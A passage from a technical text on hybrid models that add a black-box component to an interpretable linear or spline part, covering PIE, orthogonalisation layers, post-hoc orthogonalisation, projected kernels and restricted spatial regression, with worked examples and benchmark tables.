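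Wang and colleagues intend the trees to capture only interactions between features. But a tree can also split on a single feature, so the two parts overlap. The division between them depends partly on how fast each part learns, as with the two slopes trained by gradient descent.

They tested PIE on eight public data sets, and the table gives the results for five. The error is relative to that of always predicting the average. The interpretable share, as they calculate it, is the variation explained by f alone divided by the variation explained by f + g.

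| Data set | XGBoost | PIE | Curves fitted alone | PIE's curves without the trees | Interpretable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 68% |
| Power grid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Energy use | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Blog | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Crime | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 24% |

PIE was about as accurate as XGBoost on most of the data sets, clearly worse on the blog data and better on the crime data. Wang and colleagues explain the low interpretable shares by saying that curves alone predict badly there, so the trees have to do more. This fits the energy data but not the crime data. On the crime data, curves fitted alone explain 91 percent of the variation, which would be a share of about 98 percent, and yet the share in PIE is 24 percent. The trees must have taken over effects that the curves could have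 expressed. (The share also varied a great deal between the five test folds.)

The share can vary just as freely in a version of PIE with at most eight features in the interpretable part. On the power-grid data, the share fell from 82 to 33 percent with no change in error. On a Parkinson's disease data set, the share depended mostly on the penalty on the curves, and the accuracy mostly on the penalty on the trees. Choosing penalties by prediction accuracy, as Wang and colleagues do, therefore does little to constrain the share. But the share matters to users. In Wang and colleagues' survey, people found the model harder to understand when the black box supplied 40 percent of a prediction than when it supplied 10 percent, and some called the larger contribution vague.

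### Choosing an order

The best argument for fitting the interpretable part first is that the black box then cannot change it. Barbiero and colleagues call this property isolation. It requires that training the whole model and then switching off the black-box residual give the same interpretable model as training that model alone. They achieve it by training the interpretable part on its own error and the residual on what remains, much as stop-gradient training does in concept-based networks. The random seed, the network's architecture and the penalty on the trees then do not affect the coefficients. *A Double Penalty Model for Ensemble Learning* adds that starting with the simple model favors parsimony.

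The isolated part also predicts better when used without the black box. In the two-variable example, 1.8X alone has a mean squared error of 1.36, while the jointly fitted part, X, has an error of 2. A hospital that can record only X should therefore use the slope of 1.8.

But 1.8 does not measure what X adds when Z is held fixed. Isolation keeps the black box from changing a coefficient, but inputs that the interpretable part leaves out can still bias it. Joint fitting gives the right answer if the model is correct and c is below 1, and it also predicts better when the black box uses only Z. Including all the inputs in the linear part, as LM+RF does, removes much of the difference. A regression on both X and Z directly gives each a slope of 1, and only nonlinear effects can still bias these slopes.

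Sani and colleagues' model of intensive-care stays estimates the coefficients and the weights inside the black-box part together, from one set of equations, so the coefficients adjust for the black-box inputs. Wang and colleagues, who contrast the model with PIE, inaccurately describe it as built in one pass, with the interpretable part first. *NIMO* (2025), which combines linear coefficients with nonlinear interactions, also trains the two together. It requires each coefficient to match the effect of a small change in that feature on the whole predictor when the features are at their averages. Some such convention is needed when both parts use the same inputs, because joint fitting alone would leave the coefficients undetermined.

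The slope also matters for predictions outside the range of the training data. Claes and colleagues tested this on records from a power plant and on measurements of concrete strength, using the quarter of cases with the lowest outcomes as the test set. On the power-plant data, a forest alone had an error of 0.99, because it cannot predict a value below the lowest outcome in its training data. Fitting a line first and then a forest reduced the error to 0.28, which supports Zhang and colleagues' case for adding a regression. The partial-dependence procedure reduced it to 0.08. On test cases from the same range as the training data, all the combined models did equally well.

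*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrids that route each case to either a rule list or a black box, and in which either part can be trained first. Fitting the rules first lets the black box specialize in the cases it will receive.

To check an additive split, an analyst can run the alternating procedure twice, starting with a different part each time. If the slopes still differ when both runs have stopped, either the runs stopped too early or the data do not determine the split. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data determine the split, because a strongly convex penalty eventually brings the two runs together even when h = 2x. It therefore helps to also change the ratio of the penalties and check whether the slope changes while the prediction error stays the same.

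## How can the two parts be made orthogonal?

A penalty picks one split out of many, but the result changes with the strength of the penalty. We can avoid this by deciding that the interpretable part gets every effect it can express. Suppose we have some split f + g, and F is a linear space, such as the linear functions or the splines with fixed pieces. We project g onto F, call the result Pg, and move it across:

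f + g = (f + Pg) + (g − Pg).

Moving Pg to the interpretable part leaves the sum unchanged and makes the new black-box part, g − Pg, orthogonal to every function in F. For example, suppose h = 2x is split into an interpretable part 0.9x and a black-box part 1.1x. The projection of 1.1x onto the multiples of x is 1.1x itself, so the interpretable part becomes 2x and the black-box part becomes zero. Every other split of 2x gives the same result.

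Every possible remainder is now orthogonal to F, so c = 0 and the split is unique. The interpretable part is the projection of h onto F, so its coefficients include any linear trend in the true black-box effect, such as the slope of 2.5 in the age example.

### Projected kernels

Wang and Zhou choose a black-box class that has no overlap with the interpretable part before they fit the model. Their black box is a kernel regression. A kernel K(s, t) is a function of two inputs that is large when the inputs are close together. Each training case xᵢ contributes a bump centred on it, K(·, xᵢ), and the fitted function is a weighted sum of these bumps, with a penalty on roughness. A row of bumps with steadily increasing weights roughly forms a slope, so a kernel regression can approximate a line.

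Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, removes the lines from the bumps themselves. Let e₁, …, e_p be functions of length 1, orthogonal to each other, that together generate F, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the input distribution. The projected kernel is

K_F(s, t) = K(s, t) − Σᵢ eᵢ(s) E[eᵢ(X) K(X, t)] − Σⱼ eⱼ(t) E[eⱼ(X′) K(s, X′)] + Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ(s) eⱼ(t) E[eᵢ(X) eⱼ(X′) K(X, X′)].

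The second term removes everything in F from K as a function of s, and the third does the same for t. Together they subtract one piece twice, so the last term adds it back. The formula comes from earlier work on Gaussian processes, which are random functions. If K is the covariance of one, K_F is the covariance of what remains after we subtract the function's projection onto F.

For example, suppose equal numbers of patients are aged 50, 60 and 70, and let F be the straight lines in age, including constants. Let the kernel be 1 for patients of the same age, 0.5 for patients a decade apart and 0.25 for those two decades apart.

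| Age | Bump centred on 50 | The same bump after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.5 | −0.14 |
| 70 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The original bump falls with age, but the projected one has an average of zero and no slope. The projected bumps centred on 60 and 70 are multiples of the same shape, because 1, −2, 1 is the only pattern on three ages that is orthogonal to every line.

There are infinitely many such shapes over a continuous range of ages. Tuo proves that if the original kernel can produce every member of F, then every function it can produce is the sum of a member of F and a function that the projected kernel can produce.

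He also proves that, for most common kernels, the projected bumps can still pass through any finite set of points. A function can therefore be orthogonal to all lines over the whole range and still agree with a line at every age in the sample, by wiggling between those ages. With finite data, the roughness penalty is needed in addition to orthogonality, to discourage such wiggles.

Wang and Zhou choose β and g to minimize

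(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ − g(xᵢ))² + λR(g),

where xᵢᵀβ is the linear function, g comes from the projected class, and R(g) measures its roughness. They fit the two parts alternately. In an example with one input, this took fewer than three rounds, compared with about 490 for their most strongly overlapping line and sine.

### How fast the coefficients converge

For this model, Wang and Zhou's Theorem 2 gives both parts the same convergence rate as in the journal version. With p inputs and a black-box part of smoothness ν, the squared errors of g and β shrink like n^(−2ν/(2ν + p)) if λ shrinks at that rate. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the noise is not heavy-tailed.

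This is the best possible rate for g, but it is slow for a handful of coefficients. With five inputs and ν = 3.5, we would need about 11 times as much data to halve the error in β. Four times as much would be enough at the usual rate for regression coefficients, where the error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Wang and Zhou conjecture that the slow rate is optimal, because β and g depend on the same inputs and the error in estimating g may affect the estimate of β.

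The conjecture is false, and ordinary least squares provides the counterexample. Write the data as yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ* + g*(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where g* is orthogonal to all linear functions. If we ignore g* and regress y on x, then

β̂ = (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ,

β̂ − β* = ((1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ xᵢ(g*(xᵢ) + εᵢ).

The last factor is an average of n independent terms. Each has mean zero, because g* is orthogonal to x and the noise is unrelated to x, so the average shrinks like n^(−1/2). The factor before it converges to a fixed matrix. Least squares therefore converges to the β* in the theorem at the rate n^(−1/2), without estimating g*.

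The conjecture also fails as a claim about Wang and Zhou's own estimator. Tuo's method estimates the parameters of a computer simulation, and if the simulation is linear in its parameters, his estimator is the same as theirs, with the same rate for λ. He proves that the error of the parameters shrinks like n^(−1/2). Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero shows why, since it gives the formula above with g* − ĝ in place of g*. This difference is orthogonal to x and also shrinks as the data grow, so its contribution becomes negligible. The slow rate in Theorem 2 comes from the proof, which bounds the errors of β and g together and so gives β the same bound as g, which is harder to estimate.

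Estimating g improves the precision of β by a constant factor. In *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models*, Tuo and Wu (2015) show that least squares converges to the right parameters but is not efficient, meaning that another estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. Their method, which fits a flexible curve to the data and then projects it, is efficient when the noise is normal, and so is Tuo's one-step version.

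Suppose the three ages are equally common in the population, the remainder g* is 3, −6 and 3 days, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 days. A random sample may contain more 70-year-olds than 50-year-olds. The 3 extra days at age 70 then outweigh those at age 50 and tilt the regression line upwards. Such chance imbalances double the variance of the estimated slope. An estimator that also fits g* can correct for the tilt, but only if the analyst knows that the ages are equally common in the population. Tuo's and Wang and Zhou's theorems assume such knowledge, which a hospital working from its own records rarely has.

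### A layer that removes the overlap during training

A neural network has no kernel to project, but we can apply the same idea to its last hidden layer. Rügamer and colleagues do this in their semi-structured networks. Let X be the table of interpretable inputs, with one row per case and p columns, and let U be the table of outputs from the network's last hidden layer. The matrix P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ replaces any column of numbers by its best linear prediction from X. An orthogonalisation layer subtracts this prediction from each column of U, and the model becomes

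h = Xβ + (U − PU)γ,

where γ contains the network's final weights. The output is a weighted sum of the columns of U, so a sum of cleaned columns is itself clean. (If another nonlinear step followed, it could bring the linear effects back.)

Multiplying both sides by P shows that the split is unique. Since PX = X and P(U − PU) = 0, we get Ph = Xβ, so the predictions determine Xβ. They also determine β if no column of X is a weighted sum of the others. Rügamer and colleagues make the same argument by contradiction in their Theorem 1. Any linear effect that we could shift between the parts would have to lie in the network's share, but subtracting PU removes all such effects from it.

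If we train on squared error, use all the data at once and put no penalty on β, the best β does not depend on the network. The layer makes the network's contribution orthogonal to X, so β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is ordinary linear regression. This explains why the two estimates in the *deepregression* tutorial were almost the same. The network improves the predictions, but we can get the coefficients without it. For other outcomes, such as default or no default, the coefficients fitted with and without the network generally differ.

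Rügamer and colleagues tested the layer on 20 simulated data sets of 1,500 cases. Each of ten features had a linear effect and a curved effect, and the product of all ten features was left for the network to learn. The root mean squared errors of the linear coefficients were 0.01, 0.17 and 1.27 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 1 and 10. The true effects ranged from 0.2 to 2, so the estimated coefficients in the noisiest setting were nearly useless. The simulation does show that the network did not take over the curved effects. It is a poor test of whether the network can learn anything, because the product of ten numbers between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.004.

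The layer fails when X has as many linearly independent columns as there are cases. A linear function of X can then reproduce any column of numbers, so U − PU is zero and the network contributes nothing. Rügamer and colleagues call this a property rather than a limitation, since no other split would be unique.

Rügamer points out that the same thing happens with small batches. Software usually trains a network on a few dozen cases at a time, and the layer computes P from those cases alone. If X has 40 columns and each batch has 32 cases, the network contributes nothing, even if the hospital has a million records. A smaller number of columns still restricts the network. With 16 columns, for example, the layer removes half of the 32 directions in which the network's output can vary. Training also takes longer, and in Rügamer's simulations the number of extra iterations grew roughly in proportion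 to the number of columns.

A related problem is that a new patient's prediction depends on who else is in the batch. With one feature and a batch of one patient, the layer removes the network's whole contribution. Rügamer shows that the extra error variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, and recommends switching the layer off for prediction, reasoning that a trained network already produces features orthogonal to X.

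Turning the layer off for prediction seems safe only when the network has no access to X. In the simulation that supports the recommendation, Rügamer drew X separately from the network's inputs, so there was little to remove. If both parts receive the same inputs, training does not make the raw features orthogonal, because the layer removes their linear portion before it can affect the error. Suppose the right predictor is 2x, the interpretable part has a slope of 2, and the network's raw output contains 0.5x. The layer removes the 0.5x during training, but with the layer off, the model predicts 2.5x. It is safer to calculate the linear portion of the network's output once, from all the training data, and subtract that function for every new case.

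With few columns and plenty of data, the layer can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Medina-Olivares and colleagues use it in their credit-risk model, *findr*, and add a column of ones to X so that the constant also goes to the interpretable part. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. On a data set of 150,000 applicants with nine features, the AUC was 0.669 for logistic regression, 0.856 for a network alone and 0.850 for *findr*. On 30,000 Taiwanese clients with 22 features, the figures were 0.722, 0.777 and 0.774.

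Orthogonality also makes the interpretable part's share of the variation in the scores meaningful. The variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the whole, so the share lies between 0 and 1 (without orthogonality, it could be 2.25 for 2x). Medina-Olivares and colleagues found shares of 0.40 and 0.53 on the two data sets above, and between 0.75 and 0.98 on six others where logistic regression was already nearly as accurate as the network. When they simulated data with a purely linear signal and trained without a fairness penalty, the share was 1.000, so the network contributed almost none of the variation.

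They also count how often the interpretable part alone would lead to a different decision from the whole model. On a British data set it never did, although the network supplied a quarter of the variation. This is weak evidence of agreement, because only 4 percent of those applicants defaulted, and with a cut-off at a 50 percent risk both versions would accept almost everyone.

### Removing the overlap after training

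Rügamer's alternative is to train the model without any constraint and clean it up at the end. He calls this post-hoc orthogonalization:

1. Train the interpretable part and the network together, as usual.
2. Regress the network's contribution, Uγ, on X. Call the resulting coefficients α.
3. Add α to β, and subtract Xα from the network's contribution.

The predictions do not change, because the last step adds and subtracts the same thing:

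Xβ + Uγ = X(β + α) + (Uγ − Xα).

After the correction, the network part is orthogonal to X on the training data, so the split is unique for the same reason as with the layer. If two training runs divide the same predictor differently, the correction gives both the same coefficients. If the runs produce slightly different predictors, their interpretable parts differ by no more than the predictors do, because c = 0.

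With squared error, the corrected coefficients are again those of ordinary regression if training fully optimizes β without a penalty. The errors y − h are then uncorrelated with every column of X, so regressing h on X gives the same coefficients as regressing y on X. If training stops early, the two sets of coefficients can differ.

The batch problem disappears too, because step 2 needs only XᵀX and XᵀUγ. Both are sums over cases, so we can add them up batch by batch and get exactly the same answer as with all the data at once. This takes about as much computation as one extra pass through the data, which is how Rügamer could correct the model of 120 million flights. For a new patient, we subtract the linear function with the stored coefficients α from the network's output. If X has more columns than there are cases, the remainder on the training data is still zero, but this no longer makes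 the predictions worse.

Curves need more care. In a semi-structured network, X often contains the pieces of a spline, and a penalty keeps each curve smooth. Step 2 ignores this penalty, so it can move rough patterns across that the smooth curve was never supposed to contain. Rügamer's correction is

β_new = β + (XᵀX + λS)⁻¹ XᵀUγ,

where S describes the roughness penalty and λ its strength. We can take λ from the original fit, or estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the network's output. In his simulations the corrected version recovered the true curves better in some cases.

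However, a penalized step is no longer a projection, and part of the old ambiguity returns. Suppose the penalized step moves only 80 percent of a certain wiggle from the network to the curve, and the total size of this wiggle in h is 2. If training left 0.9 of it in the curve and 1.1 in the network, the curve ends up with 0.9 + 0.88 = 1.78. If training left all of it in the curve, the curve ends up with 2. Straight lines do not have this problem under the usual spline penalties, which do not penalize them. For other shapes, we could fit the penalized curve to the whole predictor h instead of to the network's share, which would give 1.6 in both cases.

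Because the correction comes last, it also works when the interpretable features are learned. Rügamer modelled Covid-19 prevalence across US regions with a neural additive model, in which a small network learns each curve. The effect of location was concentrated in the northeast before the correction, but the positive effects were mainly in the south afterwards. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) adapts the method to inputs and outputs that are whole curves. In its example, the deep network had captured almost all of the linear effect, and the interpretable part's actual weights appeared only after the correction.

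### What the benchmarks measure

Rügamer compared the two methods on six public data sets, with one curve per feature as the interpretable part. The airfoil errors mentioned earlier were 113 with the orthogonalization layer and 14 with post-hoc orthogonalization, and the large network alone had an error of 22. In the full results below, every network has 200 units in each hidden layer, and those in the orthogonalization layer column have two hidden layers.

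| Data set | Curves alone | Orthogonalisation layer | Post hoc, 1 hidden layer | Network alone, 1 hidden layer | Post hoc, 2 hidden layers | Network alone, 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 120 | 110 | 14 | 22 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 120 | 57 | 63 | 67 | 68 |
| Energy | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
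| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

On the airfoil data, the advantage of 14 over 22 appears only with a single hidden layer. With a second hidden layer, the two errors are 3.4 and 3.3. On most of the other data sets too, adding explicit curves helps a network with one hidden layer and makes little difference to a network with two. We would expect the opposite from Rügamer's argument that inputs are harder to reproduce with a deeper network.

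Rügamer labels these figures mean squared errors, but they must be root mean squared errors. The diabetes outcome has a standard deviation of about 77, so a mean squared error of 57 would mean almost perfect prediction. With this correction, the layer's error of 113 on the airfoil data looks very odd. The outcome there is a sound level that averages about 125 decibels with a standard deviation of about 7, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 7. The curves alone do just as badly as the layer, so neither model seems to have learned even the average level.

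The likely cause is slow training. At the learning rate Rügamer used, each step changes a weight by roughly 0.001, so a constant that starts at zero needs over 100,000 steps to reach 125. An unconstrained network can help supply the constant by changing hundreds of weights at once, but the layer prevents this if the curves can express a constant. Rescaling the outcome before training would probably remove most of the gap, so comparing 113 with 14 is a poor way to judge how much orthogonality worsens predictions.

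The concrete data are better evidence against the layer. On these data, the curves alone reached a reasonable error of 7.1, the model with the layer had an error of 7.2, and the unconstrained models with two hidden layers had errors of about 5. The network behind the layer evidently contributed nothing. Each of the eight curves takes up several columns of X, so the columns may well have outnumbered the cases in a batch.

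### The same step for a random forest

Post-hoc orthogonalization uses the network only through its predictions, so we can apply it to any black box. For a model that adds a random forest to a linear function, the steps are:

1. Compute the forest's contribution for a large set of cases.
2. Regress these contributions on the interpretable inputs, with a constant.
3. Add the fitted coefficients to the linear function, and subtract the fitted line from the forest's contribution.

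Suppose a hospital's model is the line 6 + 0.4u plus a forest, where u is again age in decades counted from 60. The forest contributes −0.7, −0.2 and 1.5 days at ages 50, 60 and 70, which are equally common. Regressing these three numbers on u gives 0.2 + 1.1u, so the line becomes 6.2 + 1.5u.

| Age | Line before | Forest before | Line after | Remainder after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
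| 50 | 5.6 | −0.7 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 60 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 6.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| 70 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 7.9 |

The slope has almost quadrupled without changing a single prediction.

The regression does not use the outcomes, so the hospital can include patients who are still on the ward. The hospital should preferably use patients who were not in the training data, for the same reason as in cross-fitting.

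A forest need not agree with ordinary regression, unlike a linear part that training has fully optimized. If a forest on its own shrinks all its predictions towards the average by 10 percent, the slope we extract from it is also 10 percent too small. That slope describes the forest correctly, but to find the linear trend in the actual lengths of stay, it is better to regress the outcomes themselves on age.

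Above age 70, the highest in the data, the new line rises by 1.5 days per decade and the remainder falls by 1.1. The complete model rises by only 0.4, because the forest's predictions are flat above that age and the correction leaves the sum of the two parts unchanged. If another hospital uses the new line without the remainder, its prediction for a 90-year-old patient will be 2 days higher than the complete model's.

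## What does the coefficient mean once the parts are orthogonal?

After orthogonalization, all splits of the same predictor give the same coefficients. If we train on squared error until the error stops falling, with no penalty on the interpretable part, they are also the coefficients of ordinary least squares, because the remaining errors are then uncorrelated with every interpretable input. With X as the table of interpretable inputs, β as the coefficients at the end of training and Uγ as the network's contribution,

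β + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀUγ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The left-hand side gives the coefficients after post-hoc orthogonalization. The right-hand side does not involve the network, so making the network deeper or giving it a thousand more inputs might improve predictions but would not change the coefficients. They have the same meaning as the coefficients in a regression that omits every input only the black box receives.

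### What 1.8 and 1 measure

In the earlier two-variable example, Y = X + Z plus noise, and X and Z have a correlation of 0.8. If the black box receives only Z, the split is unique without orthogonalization, and joint fitting gives X a slope of 1, as partialling out does. If we orthogonalize anyway, we project Z onto X, which gives 0.8X, and move that term to the interpretable part. The interpretable part becomes 1.8X, and the black-box part becomes Z − 0.8X, which depends on X even though X is not an input to the network.

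The variation that X and Z share has moved from one part to the other. The two slopes now measure different things:

- 1.8 is the average difference in outcome between two cases that differ by 1 in X, when we know nothing else about them.
- 1 is the average difference between two cases that differ by 1 in X and have the same Z.

Suppose X is a patient's age and Z is a frailty score, both standardized. A hospital planner who knows only the ages of next month's patients needs the coefficient of 1.8, because older patients will also tend to be frailer. A doctor comparing two equally frail patients of different ages needs the coefficient of 1. Using 1.8 would overstate the difference by 80 percent.

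With several interpretable inputs, the coefficient of age compares patients after a linear adjustment for the other interpretable inputs. It does not adjust for the inputs that only the black box receives, so these vary with age as they usually do. If the hospital moves frailty from the black box's inputs to the interpretable ones, the coefficient of age falls from 1.8 to 1, even though the predictions are the same. What the coefficients measure therefore depends on which inputs are treated as interpretable.

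### The same predictor in another population

A projection depends on how often each input value occurs, and the effect on a coefficient can be large. Take h(x) = x + x³. If x averages zero, the slope of the closest straight line is

E[x h(x)]/E[x²] = 1 + E[x⁴]/E[x²].

For x spread evenly between −1 and 1, E[x⁴] is 1/5 and E[x²] is 1/3, so the slope is 1.6. For a standard normal x, E[x⁴] is 3 and E[x²] is 1, so the slope is 4. The predictor is the same function in both populations, but in the normal one about a third of the cases lie outside the interval from −1 to 1, where the cubic term is steep. The line's share of the variation in h falls from 97 percent to 73 percent.

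So a bank that uses one scoring formula in two regions could report very different coefficients for it. If a coefficient changes from one year to the next, the applicants may have changed rather than the formula.

The coefficient can also have the wrong sign for many cases. Let h(x) = x³ − 0.3x, with x again spread evenly between −1 and 1. The closest line has slope 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, but h falls between about −0.32 and 0.32, where 3x² is less than 0.3.

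| x | h(x) | Interpretable part, 0.3x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| −0.3 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The coefficient is positive, but for nearly a third of the cases, a small increase in x lowers the prediction. If h is a risk score, someone at x = 0 who relies on the coefficient and reduces x slightly to lower their score will raise it instead.

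More data would not correct this, because 0.3 is the exact slope of the projection. Other single-number summaries of the curve give different values. The slope at the average input, which *NIMO* uses by convention, is −0.3, and the unweighted average of the slopes at all inputs is 0.7. The projection's slope falls between them because it gives more weight to slopes near the middle than to those near the ends.

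If the population narrows enough, the slope of the projection changes sign. For x spread evenly between −a and a, the slope is 0.6a² − 0.3, which is negative when a is below 0.71. At a = 0.5 it is −0.15.

### A long test in spatial statistics

Statisticians who map diseases have argued about orthogonalized coefficients since 2006. They typically have a case count for each district and want to relate it to a characteristic such as income. Neighbouring districts tend to resemble each other in ways that the characteristic does not explain, so statisticians add a spatial effect, a flexible term that tends to take similar values in neighbouring districts. This is the black-box part. Income also varies smoothly across a map, so the two parts overlap, and the coefficient of income can change a great deal when the spatial effect is added. This is known as spatial confounding. *Spatial Confounding*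 (Pim, Prates and Carvalho, 2026) traces the idea to a 1993 analysis of lung cancer in Sardinia, which called it "confounding by location".

The best-known example concerns stomach cancer in the 194 municipalities of Slovenia. Hodges and Reich (2010) used it in *Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess Up the Fixed Effect You Love* to show how much a spatial effect can change a conclusion, and Khan and Calder (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Restricted Spatial Regression Methods*. Without a spatial effect, a socioeconomic score one standard deviation higher was associated with a cancer rate about 13 percent lower (coefficient −0.137, 95 percent interval −0.175 to −0.098). With a spatial effect, the coefficient was −0.018, and the interval, −0.096 to 0.065, included zero.

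For normally distributed outcomes, Pim and colleagues give an exact formula for this shift. The coefficient in the spatial model equals the ordinary regression coefficient minus (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀγ̂, where γ̂ is the estimated spatial effect. This is the equation from the start of the section, with the spatial effect in place of the network.

According to *Community confounding in joint species distribution models*, Hodges and Reich argued that adding a spatial effect should not change the coefficient a researcher reports. In their view, researchers include the spatial effect mainly to correct the standard errors, because neighbouring districts do not provide independent evidence. They rejected the common assumption that the spatial effect stands in for missing covariates and so removes bias. A spatial effect can make a coefficient larger or smaller for reasons unrelated to missing covariates.

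Reich, Hodges and Zadnik therefore proposed restricted spatial regression in 2006. It removes from the spatial effect everything the covariates can express, using the same projection as the orthogonalization layer in a neural network. Hodges and Reich stated explicitly that this assigns to the covariates all the variation that both parts could explain. They expected the method to give the ordinary regression coefficient with an interval that reflected its uncertainty more accurately, wider than the one from ordinary regression but narrower than the one from the unrestricted spatial model.

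Khan and Calder proved that, for normally distributed outcomes, the coefficient is the ordinary regression coefficient. But its interval is usually narrower than in ordinary regression. The restricted spatial effect can't change the coefficient, but it explains some of the variation in the outcomes, which lowers the estimated noise variance and so narrows the interval. Khan and Calder compare this to overfitting a regression by adding made-up columns.

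They illustrate it with the average verbal SAT scores of 48 US states and the percentage of students eligible to take the test. They fitted 45 versions of the restricted model, with between 1 and 45 spatial patterns. The coefficients barely changed. Their variances were always below those of the ordinary regression and tended to fall as the number of patterns rose.

Khan and Calder then simulated outcomes on the map of the 48 states, with a true coefficient of 2 and a covariate that varied smoothly across the map. They generated 1,000 data sets without a spatial effect, 1,000 with a spatial effect orthogonal to the covariate, and 1,000 with an unrestricted one. The table shows how often the 95 percent intervals contained the true coefficient.

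| Fitted model | No spatial effect in the data | Orthogonal spatial effect | Unrestricted spatial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 94.4% | 98.5% | 84.6% |
| Restricted spatial regression | 93.1% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| Unrestricted spatial model | 97.0% | 99.4% | 95.3% |

In none of the 3,000 data sets did the restricted interval contain the true value when the ordinary one missed it.

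False positives were a bigger problem. In another simulation, Khan and Calder generated outcomes that depended on one smooth covariate but not on a second, and left the first out of the fitted models. Restricted spatial regression produced a false positive for the second covariate in 80 percent of the data sets, compared with 14 percent for ordinary regression and 4 percent for the unrestricted spatial model.

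Disease data are usually counts, so Khan and Calder also simulated counts on the map of Slovenia, though with only 100 data sets per setting. The restricted and ordinary regressions gave almost identical intervals, which were much too narrow. When the data contained an unrestricted spatial effect, both sets of intervals contained the true coefficient 14 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the unrestricted model. The restricted model also takes far longer to compute. Khan and Calder cite an earlier example in which a version of it took over six hours and an ordinary regression took less than a minute.

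Khan and Calder found that the unrestricted model would rarely detect an effect as small as the one in the Slovenian stomach cancer data. The model's interval around −0.018 is therefore only weak evidence that the socioeconomic score is unrelated to stomach cancer.

Zimmerman and Ver Hoef (2022), in *On Deconfounding Spatial Confounding in Linear Models*, reached a similar conclusion using classical rather than Bayesian statistics, and called the method "bad statistical practice". They proved that inference about the coefficients is generally worse with the restricted model than with the original spatial model or even ordinary regression. Predictions also get worse, though apparently not by much in practice.

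### Two coefficients with the same name

Bradley (2024), in *On Reasonable Uses of the Restricted Spatial Regression Model*, accepts both critiques but argues that they apply to only one way of reading the coefficient. Let β be the coefficient in the unrestricted spatial model, and let ν be the spatial effect. The orthogonalized coefficient is

δ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀν.

Rewriting the model in terms of δ is harmless algebra. Restricted spatial regression also assumes that δ equals β, and Bradley agrees that an estimate of δ is the wrong thing to report when a researcher wants β and the two differ.

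He also proves that, under the prior assumptions of the 2006 proposal, the restricted model gives the same conclusions about δ as the unrestricted model. The two models also assign the same probability to the data, so a researcher cannot use cross-validation or other standard comparisons of fit to choose between β and δ, and has to decide which one to measure.

In the two-variable example, β is 1 and δ is 1.8. The distinction also helps to explain the 80 percent of false alarms. Two smooth patterns on a map of 48 states are often somewhat correlated by chance. The omitted covariate then gives the irrelevant one a nonzero δ on that map even though its β is zero, so an interval that excludes zero can be correct for δ but wrong for β.

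The middle column of the table fits this explanation. There the spatial effect was orthogonal to the covariate, so δ and β were equal, and the restricted intervals contained the true value 93.8 percent of the time, close to the intended 95. But in the simulation with two covariates, the corresponding figure was 90.9 percent, so confusing δ with β may not explain all of the shortfall.

A researcher can get β from δ by subtracting an estimate of the overlap. Bradley takes this adjustment from *Restricted spatial regression in practice* and shows that it can reproduce the unrestricted model's conclusions about β. Estimating δ first can save computing time. Bradley also developed a version that estimates the relation between the two coefficients more flexibly, and in his simulations it could estimate β better than the unrestricted model or double machine learning.

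Remedies other than orthogonality can also backfire. *Re-thinking Spatial Confounding in Spatial Linear Mixed Models* (2023) distinguishes between problems caused by how the data arose and problems caused by the model used to analyze them. Methods that address only one kind of problem can distort the conclusions more than an ordinary spatial model does.

### Standard errors

The same mistake is easy to make with semi-structured networks. When a network predicts well, its errors are small. A standard error for the orthogonalized coefficient calculated from these errors is usually too small if we want the slope for the population the cases came from.

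In the two-variable example with 1,000 cases, the slope of 1.8 has a standard error of 0.037. We estimated the slope by regressing on X alone, so its sampling error comes from both the errors of the complete predictor, which have variance 1, and the remainder Z − 0.8X, which has variance 0.36. Leaving out the remainder would give a standard error of 0.032, and a 95 percent interval based on that figure would contain the true slope only about 91 percent of the time.

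The usual regression formula is correct in this example because, with normal variables, the remainder is independent of X. In general, the remainder is only uncorrelated with X, and then the usual formula can be wrong too. In the earlier hospital example, ages 50, 60 and 70 are equally common, the remainder at those ages is 3, −6 and 3 days, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 days. With a random sample of 100 patients, the results for the age slope are:

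| Method | Standard error (days per decade) | Intervals that contain the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the complete predictor | 0.37 | 83% |
| Usual regression formula | 0.64 | 98% |
| Robust formula | 0.52 | 95% |

The first method ignores the remainder. The usual formula treats the remainder as noise of equal size at every age. But the remainder is largest at age 60, in the middle of the range, where it cannot tilt the line. The robust formula allows for this by weighting each squared residual by the squared distance of that patient's age from the average:

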